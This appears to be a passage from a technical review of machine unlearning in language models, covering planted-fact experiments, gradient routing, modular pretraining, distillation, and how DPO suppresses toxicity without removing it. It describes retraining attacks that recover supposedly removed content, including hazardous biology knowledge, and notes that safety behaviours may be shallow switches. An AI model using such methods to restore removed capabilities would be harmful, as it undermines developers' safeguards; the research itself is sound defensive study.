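Guo and colleagues inferred where their models looked up each athlete's sport, but they had no independent record of where the models had stored it. Other researchers lack such a record too, and checking one localization method against another is circular because both may be wrong. When unlearning fails in the weights a method selected, researchers can't tell whether the method selected the wrong weights or whether unlearning would have failed in the right ones too.

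Lee and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared three localization methods with random selection. They tried to remove a tenth of the 4,000 question-answer pairs that two language models had learned from TOFU, the benchmark about fictitious authors. Each time, they trained only 10% of the value vectors. One method chose the vectors that contributed most to the answers, and the other two chose them by their gradients. In both models, random selection balanced forgetting and retention better than any of the three methods.

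Researchers can avoid the circularity by choosing which weights store the knowledge. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark in which Chang, Thomason and Jia planted known texts by fine-tuning a small set of weights, then tested whether localization methods could find those weights. Later experiments test whether knowing the location helps with unlearning.

### Fictional authors in a tenth of the value vectors

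Lee and colleagues planted the facts in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the 90% of TOFU that it was meant to keep. This version never saw the forget set, so it shows what perfect unlearning would produce.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors from the whole model and trained only those on the forget set. This is the true region.
3. They picked another random 10% from the remaining vectors. They then unlearned the forget set by training only the true region or only this other region.

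One of their measures is extraction strength. If an answer has n tokens and the model needs the first k before it can complete the rest correctly, then

extraction strength = 1 − k/n

A model that needs 5 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.75. Successful unlearning gives low scores on the forget set while keeping scores high on the retain set. The researchers blended the weights from before and after unlearning in 21 different proportions, plotted forgetting against retention, and measured the area under the curve. A larger area means the model forgets more for the same loss of other content.

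The table shows the average area over five random choices of regions. WGA is gradient ascent with more weight on the tokens the model is confident about. DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to its original answer.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: true region | Other region | p-value | OLMo2 7B: true region | Other region | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.61 | 0.605 | 0.609 | 0.64 |
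| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.71 | 0.639 | 0.638 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.66 | 0.568 | 0.561 | 0.36 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.37 | 0.439 | 0.437 | 0.62 |

The second measure was TOFU's forget quality when a model had kept 95% of its general ability. Forget quality compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set. The two measures gave 16 comparisons, all with p-values above 0.3. The true region had the better average in nine and the other region in seven.

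A high p-value does not prove that two things are equal, especially with only five runs. But the largest difference between regions in the table is 0.007, while the choice of method changed the area by more than 0.12 in Llama and by 0.2 in OLMo2, so any effect of location on this measure is small. A second dataset, of invented personal records, gave similar results, with areas of 0.482 for the true region and 0.473 for the other.

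A result from image classifiers supports the same conclusion. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) applies the same method for unlearning a class to either the weights with the largest gradients or random weights. On CIFAR-10, the amount of the class that could still be recovered from the network's representations differed by only 0.6 percentage points, and the two selections were equivalent in a statistical test designed to establish equality. However, nobody had planted the class in known weights, so the gradients may have been a poor guide to where the class was stored.

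Unlearning was also far from perfect in both regions. Average forget quality, measured on a logarithmic scale where zero is best, ranged from −8.6 to −14.3, so the unlearned models were still easy to tell apart from a model that had never seen the forget set.

### Cancelling a change from somewhere else

The four methods train on a model's outputs or, for RMU, on the representation at one layer, and none sets a target for the value vectors themselves. Lee and colleagues suspected that this might waste the advantage of knowing the true region, so they also tried a more direct method, which trains the MLP outputs in every layer to match those of the model that never saw the forget set. Even then, training any of three other regions reproduced those outputs about as well as training the true one.

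The key-value formula from the start of the report shows how this is possible. Suppose that planting a fact changed value vector v₇ by d, and that a question about the fact matches key 7 with strength 2 and key 90 with strength 0.5. Planting the fact has then changed the MLP's output by 2d. Unlearning can undo this in two ways:

| | Change to v₇ | Change to v₉₀ | Total effect on the output, including planting |
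|---|---|---|---|
| In the true region | −d | None | 2d − 2d = 0 |
| In another region | None | −4d | 2d − 0.5 × 4d = 0 |

The two models give identical outputs, but the second still has the planted change in v₇. If later training lowers the match with key 90 from 0.5 to 0.25, half of the planted effect returns, because 2d − 0.25 × 4d = d. In the first model, no change in match strengths can bring the effect back, because v₇ has its old value again.

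Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning does not require changing one fixed set of weights. This is reasonable if unlearning is judged by the model's outputs. However, when they trained the other region, they kept the true region frozen, so every planted value vector remained. This cannot be erasure under Deeb and Roger's strict definition, however well the model scores. Training the true region makes erasure possible but does not guarantee it, because gradient descent may hide a fact within the region instead of reversing the original change.

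Retraining could reveal this difference, but Lee and colleagues did not retrain their models. Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment gives some reason to expect a difference, because most of the birthdays came back after unlearning in layers that had never held them.

### Personal data in a scattered 5% of the weights

A testbed called LACUNA, released in July 2026, adds a test of what returns. Its developers used two OLMo language models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They continued the models' original training on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of invented people. Ordinary text could change any weight. Each group of people could change only the weights in its own mask, a random 5% that did not overlap with the other groups' masks. (Developers can also mask gradients in this way to prepare knowledge for later removal.)

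The masks consist of individual weights scattered through the attention and MLP matrices, whereas Lee and colleagues used whole value vectors. The developers also tried masks made of complete attention heads and MLP units, and the models memorized about as much with these. Mask size mattered more, since neither model memorized enough to be useful with masks of 1% or 2%.

They then tried four methods of removing one kind of detail at a time, such as email addresses. AlphaEdit edits certain lower and middle layers. MemFlex selects parts of the model where the forget set and the retain set produce different gradients. SimNPO can change all the weights. It is a version of NPO that scores a text by its average log probability per token and needs no copy of the original model. OracleGrad is given the true mask and applies gradient difference only to the weights in that mask.

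To measure localization precision, the developers gave every weight a score for how strongly unlearning had changed it. Precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the mask has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. For example, if two weights in the mask moved by 0.5 and 0.2, and three outside it moved by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, the weight in the mask moved further in five of the six possible pairs, so precision is 5/6, or 0.83. A method that changes weights without regard to the mask scores 0.5.

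Some versions of the score measure the size of the change, while others measure whether it reversed the change made by planting, or compare it with the change in a model that had nothing planted in those weights. The developers report each method's best result. For email addresses in the smaller model, they found:

| Method | Localization precision | Forget set: tokens still correct | Retain set: tokens still correct | Change in general knowledge score |
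|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 points |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 points |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100.0% | −1.8 points |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.2 points |

OracleGrad has high precision because it cannot change anything outside the mask. That precision does not show that the masked weights returned to their earlier values. The other three methods have almost the same precision but removed very different amounts, so precision does not explain how much each removed.

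For the resurfacing test, the developers retrained each model on details it had memorized about other invented people, who were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then prompted each model 200 times about each of 100 people in the forget set. A profile counted as leaked if the right detail appeared even once. This measure is sensitive, because a model that gives the detail in only 1% of attempts would have an 87% chance of leaking it (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) if the attempts were independent.

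Email addresses came back for a large share of the profiles after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, for fewer after SimNPO, and for the fewest after OracleGrad. The developers take this as evidence that precise unlearning erases information instead of hiding it. But OracleGrad had no advantage over SimNPO for the two numerical details, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. Licence numbers leaked for exactly the same profiles under both methods. The developers suggest that some profiles are hard to unlearn, and for these the location of the training made no visible difference.

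### Other explanations for OracleGrad's advantage

OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its objective, in how many weights it can change and in which ones, so LACUNA's published comparison doesn't show that OracleGrad's advantage comes from location. Testing that would have required running gradient difference on a random mask of the same size, a control Lee and colleagues used for their four methods. The comparison also doesn't include gradient difference on all the weights, which would have shown how much restricting it to 5% of them helped.

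In some cases, OracleGrad also started the resurfacing test with less left to recover. The table shows the percentage of forget-set tokens that each model still got right before retraining.

| Detail | 1B: SimNPO | 1B: OracleGrad | 7B: SimNPO | 7B: OracleGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 17.7% | 1.6% | 9.8% | 1.6% |
| Birth city | 6.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Phone number | 1.7% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 11.0% |
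| Driver's licence | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

OracleGrad initially removed much more than SimNPO for email addresses, and it was also more resistant to resurfacing there. For the numerical details, SimNPO initially removed about as much as OracleGrad or more, and OracleGrad was no longer more resistant. The difference in resistance between these two methods could therefore be largely due to how much each removed initially.

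It cannot explain everything. In the larger model, MemFlex and OracleGrad both reduced the email score to 1.6%, yet far more addresses resurfaced after MemFlex. This comparison favours the true mask and is closer than the one with SimNPO, because MemFlex, like OracleGrad, raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. But MemFlex trained for only 20 passes through the data, compared with 200 for OracleGrad. After MemFlex, the model also gave almost no probability to the email addresses it was supposed to keep, although they were still its top choice. Such a flat distribution suggests that MemFlex disturbed the model in a different way, which may itself affect what appears in 200 attempts.

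General damage complicates the results for the larger model too. SimNPO lowered the model's general knowledge score by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad never lowered it by more than 1.5. This is a practical advantage for OracleGrad, but training any random 5% of the weights might do equally little harm.

The way LACUNA divides the data may also make suppression easy. The developers always put different kinds of detail in the forget and retain sets, because some methods did poorly when both sets contained the same kind. A model can then meet the objective by blocking all email addresses, for example, without erasing any of them. Retraining on other people's addresses could remove that block. The block would be a shared inhibitor of the kind Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues proposed, and the test may mainly detect whether unlearning produced one.

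A model that passes might still fail a harder test. The retraining follows the procedure that first taught the models to answer questions, which used LoRA in only the last two layers, and it includes none of the removed details. In experiments on TOFU, *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares retraining on the retain set, the forget set and both together. Using both recovered the most forgotten content for every unlearning method, and some models that seemed robust after retraining on the retain set alone recovered most of that content when the forget set was added. LACUNA's developers are unsure why less resurfaced in the larger model and say their attack may be too simple for it.

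### How far the two experiments disagree

The two experiments seem to give opposite answers about whether unlearning should target the true location, but they differ in almost every respect:

| | Lee and colleagues | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| Planted content | Facts about fictional authors | Personal details of invented people |
| Storage place | 10% of value vectors | 5% of single weights, in attention and MLPs |
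| Unlearning in the true place | Four methods | Gradient difference |
| Unlearning elsewhere | The same four methods in a random region of equal size | Three other methods, none limited to a random mask |
| Main measures | Forgetting and retention | Forgetting, retention, general ability and resurfacing |
| Retraining | No | Yes, on other people's details |
| Advantage of the true place | None detected | Clear for email addresses, none over SimNPO for numerical details |

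Both results could be correct. Training the wrong weights may hide content as effectively as training the right ones, but leave it easier to recover, as the example with v₇ and v₉₀ suggests. The evidence that it hides content as effectively is good, because Lee and colleagues changed only the location. The evidence that the content is easier to recover is much weaker, because LACUNA's developers also changed the objective and the number of trainable weights.

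A third planting experiment supports the finding about outputs. In *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), Qian, Hong and colleagues planted 36 invented facts through known sets of weights, some of which were LoRA matrices. A localization score identified the right set with an accuracy of 0.981, on the same scale as LACUNA's precision. Yet the set that held a fact was the better place to unlearn it in only 17 cases, while unlearning through LoRA was better in 35. These counts are consistent if about half the facts were stored in LoRA matrices and unlearning through LoRA nearly always worked better, wherever the fact was stored.

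The best weights to train also depended on the objective. Qian, Hong and colleagues ranked groups of weights by the predicted effect of a small unlearning step in each:

score = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

F is the predicted forgetting, R and P are the predicted damage to the retain set and to other protected behaviour, N is the predicted change in unrelated behaviour, and ε prevents division by zero. All four predictions come from the overlap between the step and the relevant gradient. With N at 1 and ε negligible, a group with a forgetting effect of 5 and damage of 4 scores 1, while a group with 3 and 0.5 scores 2.5. The second group is the better choice even if the first holds more of the fact. Selecting value vectors separately for NPO and SimNPO produced two equal-sized sets that shared only about a quarter of their vectors, although the two objectives are closely related.

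They also tested their method on LACUNA with the objective held fixed. It balanced forgetting and damage better than the competing selections in all six comparisons under NPO and SimNPO. Under gradient difference, OracleGrad's objective, several competing selections did better. These tests are not the control that OracleGrad lacks. The selections consist of whole value vectors, while LACUNA's masks scatter single weights through every matrix, so no selection of this kind can match the true mask. The score also measures the model after unlearning but before any retraining.

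### An experiment that could decide

A decisive experiment would combine Lee and colleagues' control with a strong relearning test. Researchers would plant independent facts in a known region, then unlearn them using the same objective in that region, in several random regions of the same size, and in the whole model. They would stop each run at the same accuracy on the forget set and the same general ability. Then they would retrain each model on half of the removed facts, with all weights free to change, and test it on the other half.

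These experiments would also need a control model that never trained on the planted facts. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes a suitable one, a twin trained on the same text in the same order with only the forget-set facts removed. Building this twin is practical because researchers plant the facts in a short period of extra training, so they don't have to repeat the original training.

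Retraining must not include the facts used for testing. When the edited models in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* were trained on the secret itself, they recovered it within three steps. The unedited model needed two steps to pass the same threshold, so the location of an edit could make little difference.

Retraining also has to last long enough, because changes along the minor directions that Xiao and colleagues targeted reverse slowly. Researchers could mistake slow recovery for erasure in a short test, so they should measure accuracy at several points during retraining and compare the whole curves.

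The possible results have different explanations:

| Recovery above the twin model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Low in the true region, high in random regions and the whole model | Location affects durability |
| Low in all small regions, high in the whole model | Limiting the number of trainable weights helps, wherever they are |
| Similar everywhere | LACUNA's result came from the objective or from unequal initial removal |

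Repeating the experiment with several objectives would show whether the answer is general. Lee and colleagues already have most of the necessary models, since their first step produces a network that never saw the forget set. That network would only need the same extra training as the planted model, without the forget set, to be a full twin.

### Planted and natural storage

Even a clear result would apply most directly to knowledge that experimenters have confined to chosen weights. In ordinary training, gradients can change every weight, and a fact may end up spread over many weights or share them with other facts. Lee and colleagues chose to train 10% of the weights partly because the model then learned about as well as when they trained all of them. They hoped this would make the planted facts more like ordinary ones, but a model can learn about as well and still store facts differently.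 In LACUNA, the models memorized clearly less with masks than without them.

Researchers also plant facts late, after the model has learned most of its language and knowledge. Deeb and Roger found that facts added by fine-tuning could be much easier to remove than facts from the original training. A method that erases planted facts may therefore fail on facts from the original training, even if researchers locate them correctly. Planting experiments can still refute the general claim that knowing where a fact is stored helps to remove it. If knowing the exact location gives no advantage, an imperfect estimate is unlikely to do better for the same kind of fact.

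Neither experiment provides evidence about depth. The true and random regions are both scattered through the whole network, so they contain similar shares of lower and upper layers. Layers could differ greatly even if the two regions did not, and an advantage for the true region would not favour any layer. Testing depth would require planting the same facts in the lower, middle or upper layers of separate copies of a model, then unlearning the facts in each copy, both in the layers that hold them and in the others.

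## Deciding during training where knowledge is stored

In the planting experiments, researchers trained content into known weights and then tried to remove it with more training. Developers who choose in advance where content is stored have a simpler option, which is to keep it in weights that hold little else and then set those weights to zero. The main alternative is data filtering, which leaves the unwanted text out of training. If the filter caught all the relevant text, the model never learned the content and can serve as a never-trained control.

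### Routing gradients to reserved weights

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed letting the label on each piece of training data determine which weights it can change. For removing knowledge from a language model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Label the text to be forgotten, or as much of it as possible.
2. Add extra units to some layers of the network and reserve them for that text.
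3. Train the network from random weights. Labelled text changes the reserved units but has little or no effect on the other weights in those layers. All other text trains the network normally.
4. Delete the reserved units, then train briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

In its simplest form, the update for an example x is

Δθ = −η × m(x) × g(x)

where η is the learning rate, g(x) is the gradient and m(x) is a mask with one entry for each weight. For labelled text, the mask is 1 for reserved weights and 0 for the others. The mask affects only the updates, so every weight still takes part in the model's predictions.

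Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a transformer with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. They wanted it to forget stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. When all of these stories were labelled, data filtering was the most resistant to retraining. Routing did about as well as RMU, the method that scrambles internal activations, once they corrected for general damage. When some labels were missing, routing removed more than filtering did, both before and after retraining on 64 of the forgotten stories. But performance on the other stories fell as the amount of routed text grew.

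One experiment with a 700-million-weight model routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP units in each of the lowest eight layers. Deleting those units initially caused general damage, raising the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 training steps on web text and 20 on two biology documents, the loss remained 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 on web text. The biology figure was still 0.17 when the 20 routed tokens were left out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. Retraining on two documents is a mild test of whether the lost knowledge can be recovered.

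### Why unlabelled text can settle there too

Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage over filtering to what they call absorption. Labelled text creates useful features in the reserved weights. These features also help predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the other weights to correct.

Suppose a network has two weights, an ordinary weight r and a reserved weight s, which both start at zero. Its output for any text on the unwanted subject is r + s, and the correct output is 1. Labelled text trains only s, until it reaches 0.9. Unlabelled text then trains both weights equally, so each rises by 0.05 to remove the remaining error of 0.1.

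| Training | r | s | Output after deleting s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training of both weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Routing the labelled text first | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Filtering out the labelled text, no reserved weight | 1 | – | 1 |

Filtering fails here because r can learn the whole answer from the unlabelled text alone. In practice, labelled and unlabelled texts are mixed, so the separation would be less clean.

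The account also explains why DEMix, another modular design, did worse. DEMix gives each kind of text its own MLPs and uses only one set for each prediction. Unlabelled text on the unwanted subject therefore passes only through the ordinary MLPs, which have to learn it. When labels were incomplete, deleting the MLPs for the unwanted subject did not make the model forget it.

Reserved weights may also receive a larger share of each update, because a unit that responds strongly to a text gets a larger gradient from it. The evidence is mixed. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found that text in the language to be forgotten produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved weights than in the others, even without a mask. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied routing to behaviours in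 models with up to 32 billion weights. They saw no such strong separation in small exploratory tests, and they call their own evidence for absorption weak.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves one of the 32 attention heads and 64 MLP units in every layer, and divides the training text into three groups:

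| Text | Weights used for prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Reserved only |
| Confidently labelled as wanted | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Everything else | All | All |

The second group teaches the model to work without its reserved weights. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally, then discards those for the weights it protects. The earlier method, by Cloud and colleagues, blocked gradients as they passed through the outputs of certain units, which also changed the gradients for the layers below and still let unwanted text update some shared weights.

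To measure the effect of missing labels, researchers trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the content to be removed. For the largest model, which had 64 million weights, they left a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or 0.7%. With filtering, the leakage would be 100% by definition, because the model would train normally on the unlabelled Spanish.

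Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. But the larger models also trained on more text and reserved a smaller share of their units, so model size may not be the only cause.

In the more realistic test, a model with 254 million weights was trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's classifier assigned each article to a topic, and biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. Other articles also contain some biology, which these labels missed. The test compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

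The researchers expressed each model's loss as a compute penalty, meaning how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. The aim was a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

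SGTM removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. It reduced general knowledge about as much as losing 5% of the training would. The filtered models improved on general knowledge because the same total computation went to fewer subjects.

To test relearning, the researchers trained all the weights on equal amounts of biology and other text until the loss on biology matched an ordinary model's.

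| Removal method | Training steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology articles (3.7% of 3.7 billion). After SGTM, a model needed about two-thirds of that amount to relearn the subject, which is close to learning it from the beginning. After RMU, a model needed less than a tenth.

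SGTM's slightly worse general knowledge might have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues also retrained versions of the filtered models from earlier in training, when their general knowledge was about as poor as SGTM's. In this comparison, SGTM took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model, and it stayed ahead of the strictly filtered one for roughly the first 100 steps.

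General degradation therefore doesn't explain why SGTM is about as durable as filtering, though it may account for SGTM's small advantage over the weak filter in the main test. SGTM's loss on biology fell faster than the weakly filtered model's until the two curves met. The researchers take this as a sign that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially. They did not run the same check on RMU, but a sevenfold gap is hard to attribute to a 5% loss of training.

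With perfect labels, much of SGTM's durability would follow from its design, because the weights that survive deletion would never have been updated on the unwanted text. The more informative finding is that the removal remains durable when biology is scattered through articles with other labels.

### Larger models and finer divisions

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended routing to several subjects at once and to models with up to 5 billion weights. Its method, GRAM, adds a small MLP module to every layer for each restricted subject. A developer can then remove any combination of modules, for example to give virologists a version that keeps only the virology modules.

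The first test used children's stories and a network with 26 million weights. The table gives the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would reach the same loss, so lower is better for the removed topics. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability. The LoRA version trains the main network on filtered data, then adds a separate set of LoRA matrices for each topic.

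| Method | Other topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA for each topic | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The figures for removed topics are high even with filtering, because the model learns most of the language used in these topics from other stories. The model regained almost the same amount with GRAM as with filtering, while MaxEnt lost nearly all its effect.

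The researchers then used scientific papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, along with code in the programming language Lisp. Both GRAM and the LoRA version had results close to those of data filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The gap between removed and retained subjects widened with size. The two largest sizes had only one run each. The retraining used only about half a million tokens per subject, so these results don't show how well the models would withstand a longer attack.

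GRAM's advantage appeared when half the training data had no labels. In models with 800 million weights, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Those two methods treated unlabelled text as ordinary text, so the main network learned from it. GRAM let unlabelled text update every module as well as the main network. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption but have not tested that explanation directly.

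Reserving separate weights for every subject becomes impractical when there are millions of subjects. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) instead let different sources share a pool of units. Their model has a billion weights, and each of its layers contains 500 units that are always active and a pool of 8,000 others. Each Wikipedia article activates a pseudorandom set of 100 pool units determined by its title, so two articles share about 1.25 pool units per layer on average (100 × 100 / 8,000).

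The method relies on interference, rather than a gradient mask, to keep facts specific to one article out of the shared units. Every article trains those units, so such a fact keeps being overwritten there, but it survives in units that few other articles use. Once these less-used units predict the fact well, little error remains to train the others on it. This isolation depends on consistent labels. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), whose design this one builds on, reports that isolation became less effective when half of the repetitions of a text activated the wrong units.

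Ghosal and colleagues tested relearning by training one model on web text and the Harry Potter books, and a control on the web text alone. With the books' units switched off, the first model relearned held-out passages at almost the same rate as the control. The unlearning method NPO, applied to an ordinary transformer, lost its effect within 10 steps. This experiment has the cleanest never-trained control of the routing experiments. However, switching units off leaves the content in the weights, so developers would have to set those units to zero before releasing a model.

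### Copying the outputs into new weights

Another way to avoid leaving traces is to discard the old weights altogether. Distillation trains one network, the student, to give the same output probabilities as another, the teacher. If p is the teacher's distribution over possible next tokens and q is the student's, training minimizes

KL(p‖q) = sum over tokens of p log(p/q)

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used this to test whether perfect outputs make unlearning durable.

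They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a control model on the English alone. Then they trained two student models to copy the control. One student started with the bilingual model's weights, and the other started with random weights. Both matched the control's outputs almost perfectly, including on Korean text.

The researchers next trained all three on Korean for up to 500 steps at several learning rates, and took the fastest recovery for each. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the student with new weights followed nearly the same curve as the control. The result was similar in a second experiment, which aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

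The two students had almost identical outputs, so the difference in relearning must come from what remained in their weights. This supports the distinction between suppression and erasure more directly than most unlearning experiments can, because differences in initial removal cannot explain the result.

Developers rarely have a model to copy that was never trained on the unwanted content. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore unlearned the content with gradient difference, MaxEnt or RMU, then distilled the unlearned model (the teacher) into a network with random weights (the student). This slowed relearning in every case, sometimes almost to the speed of a model trained on filtered data. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems and only 62% of the wanted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for MaxEnt's teacher. A student can learn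 any unwanted content that remains in its teacher's outputs, as well as the teacher's mistakes.

Training a whole new network is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, replaces each weight with

θ_new = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, α controls the amount of damage and β controls the scale of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.3 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.218. Distillation then continues until the damaged network recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or has gone through the training data once.

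More damage slowed relearning but took longer to repair. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with computation, while arithmetic showed useful gains only when α was at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO used 60 to 80% of the computation needed to retrain from scratch and matched the resistance of a filtered model. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. The amount of noise mattered much less than α, and shrinking the weights alone could also work.

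The results were weaker for an existing model, Gemma-2-2B. UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity but lowered general knowledge scores by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between slowing relearning and preserving general knowledge. The researchers suspect that they did not train long enough to repair the damage, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

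### What exclusive storage explains

SGTM, GRAM and the Harry Potter experiment suggest that deletion works well when the content is in known weights and almost nowhere else. Knowing the location alone is not enough. Lee, Hwang and colleagues found no advantage in restricting unlearning to the value vectors that held planted facts, but they unlearned the facts through further training, which may only hide them. Routing instead ends by deleting the reserved weights, and the model has usually been trained to work without them.

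Two comparisons also show that separating the weights more strictly helps removal. When Shilov and colleagues let biology text update some shared weights, the model kept more general knowledge, but the overall balance between forgetting and retention got worse. When Ghosal and colleagues increased the overlap between the sets of units selected for different articles, slightly more of each article leaked into the shared units. Neither comparison included retraining, so they don't show how much strict separation adds to durability.

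These results do not show that any particular depth is better. SGTM reserves weights in every layer, as do GRAM and the Wikipedia model with a shared pool. Cloud and colleagues used the lowest eight layers for virology, but their success does not show that eight upper layers would have done worse. As with planted facts, a test of depth would need separate models that differ only in which layers hold the content.

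Distillation gives another reason not to attribute durable removal to layer depth. It worked without anyone locating the layers that held Korean or multiplication, because the new student kept none of the old weights. UNDO also damages all layers by the same rule. In both approaches, the durability of the removal seems to depend on how little the final weights retain from training on the content, wherever it was stored.

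### The costs of choosing in advance

Routing requires developers to know before training what they may later want to remove. They can tolerate some missing labels, but they cannot route a subject nobody thought of. Developers can remove any of about 6 million articles from Ghosal and colleagues' model, but a request to remove one person's details from many articles would not match any of these units. Distillation avoids this problem because developers can choose after training what to remove.

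Labels can also mark harmless text as hazardous. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the relevant text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Filtering with it would discard more than 8% of the training data. Routing keeps this text in training, but what the model learns from it may be lost when the reserved weights are removed.

A model may also rebuild deleted content from related knowledge. When Ghosal and colleagues retrained a model without certain Wikipedia articles, it could still predict some facts found only in those articles, presumably by inferring them from other articles. Switching off the articles' units left these facts intact too. This is the right result if the aim is to imitate a model that never saw the articles, but not if the aim is to keep the facts secret. The problem is greater for dangerous skills, since much of the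 knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Data filtering has the same weakness, and neither method stops a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt.

Finally, a small reserved region may not have room for all the knowledge assigned to it. Before deletion, SGTM's Wikipedia model knew only as much biology as an ordinary model would learn with 85% less computation. This is a problem if developers want to offer the full model to trusted researchers. Enlarging the region to 256 units per layer and letting biology text update some shared weights reduced this computation penalty to 30%. However, the modified model also kept more biology after deletion, with a penalty of 88% compared with 99% for the strict version.

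## How long trained-in behaviours last, and whether their layer matters

Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests, avoid abusive language and follow other rules of behaviour. A behaviour may take up much less of the network than a body of facts. To refuse a request for help with fraud, a model has to understand the request, recognize it as harmful and write a suitable reply. It can learn most of this from ordinary text before safety training, which may add little more than a switch that selects refusal when the model recognizes harm. In that case, the switch and the abilities it acts on could be in different layers, and the switch could fail while the abilities remain.

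### Switches on abilities that remain

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT2-medium, a small model with 24 layers. They trained a probe to recognize toxic comments and looked for value vectors that pointed in a similar direction. The best matches, mostly in layers 12 to 19, promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the vector at the last layer lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305, so the similarity to the probe reflected a real effect on the output.

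The researchers then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of possible continuations and minimizes

loss = −log σ(β log(p₊/p₊⁰) − β log(p₋/p₋⁰))

Here p₊ is the probability of the preferred, non-toxic continuation, p₋ is the probability of the toxic one, and the superscript 0 marks the original model. Toxicity fell to 0.208. The toxic value vectors hardly changed, but their match strengths dropped. Tiny changes to many value vectors in lower layers added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the toxic keys.

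Suppose a toxic key is (1, −1) and the residual stream reaches it as (3, 1), which gives a match strength of 3 − 1 = 2. If training makes each of eight lower layers subtract 0.25 from the stream's first number, the stream arrives as (1, 1) and the match strength is zero. The toxic value vector now adds nothing to the output, although neither it nor its key has changed. The new behaviour is spread across all eight layers, so undoing one layer's change would raise the match strength to only 0.25.

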